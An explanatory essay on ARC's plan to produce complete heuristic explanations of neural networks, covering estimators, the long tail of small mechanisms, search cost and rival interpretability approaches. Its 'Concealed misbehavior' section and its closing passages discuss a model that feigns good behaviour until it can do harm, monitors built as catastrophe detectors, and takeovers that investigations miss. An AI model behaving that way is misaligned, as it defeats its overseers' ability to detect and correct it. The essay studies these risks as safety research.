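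Training adjusts every weight to reduce the same loss, so we have good reason to expect many small contributions to push in the same direction. The arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B, for example, each raise the score of the correct answer a little. An estimator that treated their contributions as unrelated to the correct answer would predict that the model can hardly do arithmetic.

ARC can reply that a shared lean is itself structure and takes little space to describe. Advice that states the average lean, a single number, removes the nδ term without listing any of the 3,200 effects. This is a good reply when the effects lean the same way on most inputs. It helps much less when they line up only on a few unusual inputs, which are the ones an attacker trying to break the network looks for. The average lean is then close to zero, so the advice has to describe those inputs as well.

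It can also be hard to choose the default assumption. A commenter on ARC's plans asked which independence assumption would describe the random texture of cat fur in a network that detects or generates it, and knew of no proposal. Treating the pixels as independent would describe TV static rather than fur.

### Concealed misbehavior

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, objected in 2025 that an algorithm with limited compute would spend it on the wrong things. When he worked at ARC, the plan was to limit the search for explanations to a percentage of the training compute, and to score explanations so that the search would cover the most important behavior first. He did not see how anyone could construct such a score. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

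The search for explanations might use too much compute on things that don't matter. A model may use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned any theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better. But finding it would mean rediscovering Newton's theory, and nothing limits how much compute that could take. The search might run out of compute before it reached anything dangerous.

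The opposite danger is leaving out a behavior that hardly affects the loss, such as concealed misbehavior. Suppose a model behaves well in every test. It may be well behaved, or it may be pretending until it gets an opportunity to do harm, and both accounts predict the same test results. Describing the pretense therefore removes no surprise from those results, so if the description takes 60 bits, including it raises the total surprise by 60 bits.

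A model that occasionally slips gives the search slightly more evidence. Suppose it misbehaves once in a billion runs, and an explanation that omits the pretense already assigns that probability to a slip. Each slip then adds log₂(10⁹), or about 30 bits, of surprise. Explaining the slips would offset the 60-bit description only after two of them, which take about two billion runs.

A defender of ARC's plan replied that gradient descent already solves the same allocation problem. Just by reducing the loss, it memorizes that "Obama" follows "Barack" and compresses facts about falling fruit into something more general. A score for explanations could imitate this by accepting as brute facts only what training treats as brute facts, which would not include a model's intention to deceive. Matolcsi answered that this accounts for a network's good model of the world. But scheming neither improves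 the model's performance nor makes the explanation simpler, so the argument does not show why the search would reliably explain scheming while ignoring everything else that is irrelevant to performance.

ARC had considered allocating the effort by working backwards from a catastrophe detector. Researchers would attach the detector to the model, treat the two as one network, and look for an explanation of why it so rarely reports a catastrophe. The search would then favor the parts of the model that affect the detector's output. The detector could be far too slow for everyday use, such as a weaker but trusted model that spends a very long time evaluating each action. Matolcsi objected that nobody had a plan for tracing the detector's output back to the relevant parts.

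Hilton suggested another remedy in 2024. Researchers would first find an explanation of the model's average loss, which should encourage a rich account of its behavior, and then adjust that explanation using an objective focused on the rare behavior of interest. This seems well suited to failures that someone has already thought of, but it is less clear how it would help with unforeseen ones.

Christiano's reply in 2026 was that ARC no longer needs to allocate effort in this way. ARC now imagines a family of estimators,

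Gₘ(X | π),

where m is the amount of compute, X is the quantity to estimate, and π is one explanation of the whole model. The search learns π over the course of training to make sense of the model itself, instead of choosing particular behaviors to explain. The endless unimportant details go into the work that Gₘ does as m grows. Deceptive reasoning would be learned structure, so it would belong in π however little it affected the loss.

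This answer is better than the earlier ones because the search no longer depends on guessing what is important. But a lot depends on how the search learns π. If a mechanism matters in only one context in a billion, then, as with other rare events, an estimator that ignores it can still match sampling until the budget reaches about a billion runs.

The matching sampling principle ultimately requires π to include the mechanism, because the same π has to work for every budget. But if a search improved π by reducing its errors on ordinary questions at feasible budgets, including the mechanism would help almost not at all. Extra advice for special questions doesn't solve this problem. Picking out one context in a billion takes about 30 bits, so about 30 more bits of advice might cover it, but anyone who can pick out the context can run the model there. Christiano's reply therefore needs a search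 that records structure because training created it, even when the record doesn't improve any estimate that researchers can check. ARC hopes to build such a search by monitoring training but has not yet done so.

### The cost of the search

If an algorithm finds the explanations, the long tail becomes a question of how much compute the algorithm needs. In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gave a reason to think that the amount would be feasible. The simplest hope was that explanations are smaller than the models they explain. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, this would mean that an explanation of why the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated, for example, needs at most 175 billion parameters.

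There are 2ᴺ possible models with N bits of weights, and no more than about 2ᴺ explanations of N bits or fewer. A blind search for the explanation would then take no longer than a blind search for the model, provided that researchers can test an explanation as easily as they can measure a loss. Real training improves a model in small steps, so the argument has to hold for each step. If researchers have a good explanation of the model before a step, the change needed to update it must be no larger than the change to the model.

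ARC conceded that the simple hope is not quite plausible. Its counterexample was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Writing down the rule takes perhaps 200 bits, but explaining why two patterns tend to occur together might involve a particular arrangement of 250 cells, which takes 250 bits to specify. In larger cases the gap has no limit. Some arguments about what a network does can therefore be longer than the description of its weights, even though the weights limit what it stores.

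ARC answered that an arrangement, such as a gliding pattern that keeps emerging from a random grid, can cause a strong correlation only if it often arises by chance. A search that uses as much compute as simulating the random grid will find such patterns about as quickly as they emerge. This works for common mechanisms, but an arrangement that emerges once in a billion runs would take about a billion runs to find, which is no better than sampling. For rare mechanisms, ARC again has to rely on catching them during training.

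ARC now allows the search for an explanation to use as much compute as training the model did. It calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers it "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training. Competing developers may not consider the doubled cost small, and they would also have to store an explanation that could be as large as the model. In a footnote to ARC's 2026 overview, Winer writes that it is very loosely correct to describe the approach as training a second model that ARC knows to be honest. The second model would need to learn the same long tail as the first, including rules of thumb about which moves to consider in a particular Go position.

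There is little evidence so far about how much compute the approach needs in practice. ARC's researchers found all of its explanations of trained networks by hand, so nobody has yet measured how the compute needed for an automatic search grows.

### Partial, readable and exhaustive accounts

ARC wants an exhaustive account so it can estimate failures that nobody has seen. Other interpretability researchers have different uses in mind and treat the tail differently.

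| Approach | Who uses the explanation | What happens to small mechanisms | How researchers judge success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic interpretability | People | Leave out those the task does not need | Measurable benefit on a chosen problem |
| Ambitious interpretability | People | Fit those that matter into readable circuits | How much of the behavior the circuit reproduces |
| ARC | An algorithm | Record all that training created | Accuracy compared with sampling for the same compute |

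Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind takes the pragmatic view that partial understanding is often enough to be useful. Christiano's own estimates partly support this. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI. Otherwise, they could work in principle, though he thinks developers may still apply them badly. He also says he understands why people choose more pragmatic approaches, given how hard the ambitious projects are.

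He cautions that the less ambitious forms of interpretability mostly help to detect misalignment or shape how a model generalizes, and that a developer who detects misalignment may have no good way to fix it. A partial account can also be good enough for a network's average output but useless for its rare inputs, as an account of only the first two neurons of g would be.

Gao argues for the ambitious view that people can understand what matters in a network through readable circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend its philosophical basis. They hold that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand, and that it makes sense to ask how faithfully an explanation fits a particular model. They acknowledge that the field depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. ARC relies on a similar conjecture, that every computational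 phenomenon has an explanation, but it does not need people to understand the explanation.

Experience so far gives some reason to doubt that the important parts of a network are always readable. Researchers first looked for neurons that each matched one concept, such as cats, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* they quickly learned that modern AI has nothing like that. Gao's group responded by training networks that are easier to interpret, which shortens the long tail instead of documenting it. ARC has ruled this out for itself. Winer regards training a network whose architecture developers chose for performance, with no particular thought for interpretability, as a necessary step. If readable networks could match the performance of ordinary ones, ARC's exhaustive accounts would be much less necessary.

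In 2022 ARC argued that finding any explanation is probably much easier than finding one that people can understand. It expected obstacles to its own plan to also be obstacles to mechanistic interpretability. Christiano still considers the most ambitious interpretability research quite similar to ARC's and thinks ARC's version is significantly more likely to work.

The comparison is fair on readability, but ARC also requires completeness, which is a higher bar. ARC acknowledged in 2022 that its goal could turn out to be the more ambitious one, since an explanation that seems right may not be a formally valid heuristic argument. The results support this, as researchers have found partial circuits in language models with billions of parameters, while ARC has not gone beyond 32 parameters.

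The approaches also differ over what counts as progress. The summary of Hilton's 2025 talk suggests that the matching sampling principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability in a way tied to practical value. One critic thought that requiring interpretability to beat simpler methods at useful tasks was too demanding for a young science. By that standard, the critic wrote, Darwin would have earned no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops.

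ARC gives up readability to gain completeness. Christiano's example is a neural network that plays chess. An estimator that used the explanation would give the network a lower chance of winning in games where it was not trying, even though the explanation would not teach a person the rules of chess and its output would never include the word "trying". For an attempted takeover, the question would be how likely an investigation is to find that something has gone horribly wrong. Christiano admits that this would miss a takeover that an investigation would not notice.
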